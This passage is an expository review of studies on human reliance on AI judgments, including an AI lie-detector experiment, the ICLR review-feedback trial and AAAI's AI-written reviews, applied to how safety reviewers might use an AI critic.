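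People can also reject a model's judgment when they should accept it. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people read written statements along with verdicts from a fictitious AI lie detector. The detector was right 89% of the time for some people and 54% of the time for others. People followed the more accurate version more closely. But the more confident a verdict was, the more they departed from it, especially when the verdict was that someone was lying. Their changes either reduced accuracy or didn't improve it.

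Loconte and colleagues suggest that people overrated their own ability to spot lies and were reluctant to accuse anyone. A reviewer could be similarly reluctant to accept an AI critic's confident verdict that a colleague's safety argument is wrong. She would then trust the colleague too much, whereas participants in Shi and colleagues' experiment seem to have trusted the model too much. Telling reviewers to rely on AI more, or less, would help with only one of these errors.

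### Expert reviewers

The largest trial with experts took place at ICLR, a major AI research conference. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) built a system that read people's reviews of submitted papers and suggested improvements. They randomly selected about half of nearly 45,000 reviews to receive its feedback. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on the Llama model. The system pointed out that the paper already contained results for Llama 2, and the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead.

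Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27% revised their reviews, compared with 9% of the control group. Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. The reviewers in all 100 cases had adopted most of the suggestions, so the figure overstates how much the feedback improved the average review.

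The feedback had little effect on reviewers' verdicts. Average changes in scores did not differ significantly between the groups. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of the others, also not a significant difference. This isn't surprising, because the system mostly asked reviewers to make vague comments more specific, and its designers told it not to suggest new criticisms of the paper. It also rarely pointed out misunderstandings, because it could do so only when it was certain and could quote the passage the reviewer had missed.

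Reviewers might not have welcomed a stronger challenge. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed and interviewed people who had used the system, and found that reviewers appreciated help with clarity but resisted feedback that questioned their evaluation of a paper. Safety reviewers may react the same way, and an AI critic is of little use if it improves only the wording of their reports.

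Another conference, AAAI, went further and had an AI system write full reviews. In a survey with 5,834 responses, reported in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), authors, reviewers and organisers rated the AI reviews above human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. These ratings are opinions, and people may prefer a thorough, well-written review even if it misses the main problem. The researchers also planted errors in published papers, and their system caught significantly more of them than an ordinary language model did.

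Neither conference tested whether AI made reviewers' judgments of papers more accurate. An experiment with planted errors could test this. Reviewers' time would be by far the largest expense, since ICLR's AI feedback took about a minute and cost about 50 cents per review.

### Writing objections or receiving them

No trial seems to have compared objections that people write themselves with objections that an AI gives them. An AI's list may cover more, but a reviewer might think harder about the argument when writing her own, and she will usually understand an objection better if she came up with it.

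Receiving objections could even increase a reviewer's confidence. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that people who asked for AI advice on planning an event and then didn't rely on it became more confident in themselves. The researchers suggest that people took this as evidence that they could manage without help. A reviewer who asks for ten objections and dismisses them all might similarly feel that she has confirmed her judgment. That would be reasonable only if she had checked the objections rather than just skimmed them.

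There is some evidence that AI objections can help groups. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a language model acted as devil's advocate for teams that were predicting risks. Under some conditions, the model improved the teams' decisions by leading them to examine the information more carefully. It is unclear whether the teams would have gained as much from writing down their own doubts.

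To find out, researchers running an experiment with planted flaws could randomly assign reviewers to write their own objections, read an AI's, do both or do neither. A safety team can learn part of the answer from its ordinary work by having reviewers write their objections before opening the AI's list. If hardly any of the AI's additional objections hold up when checked, the team is probably better off without the list.
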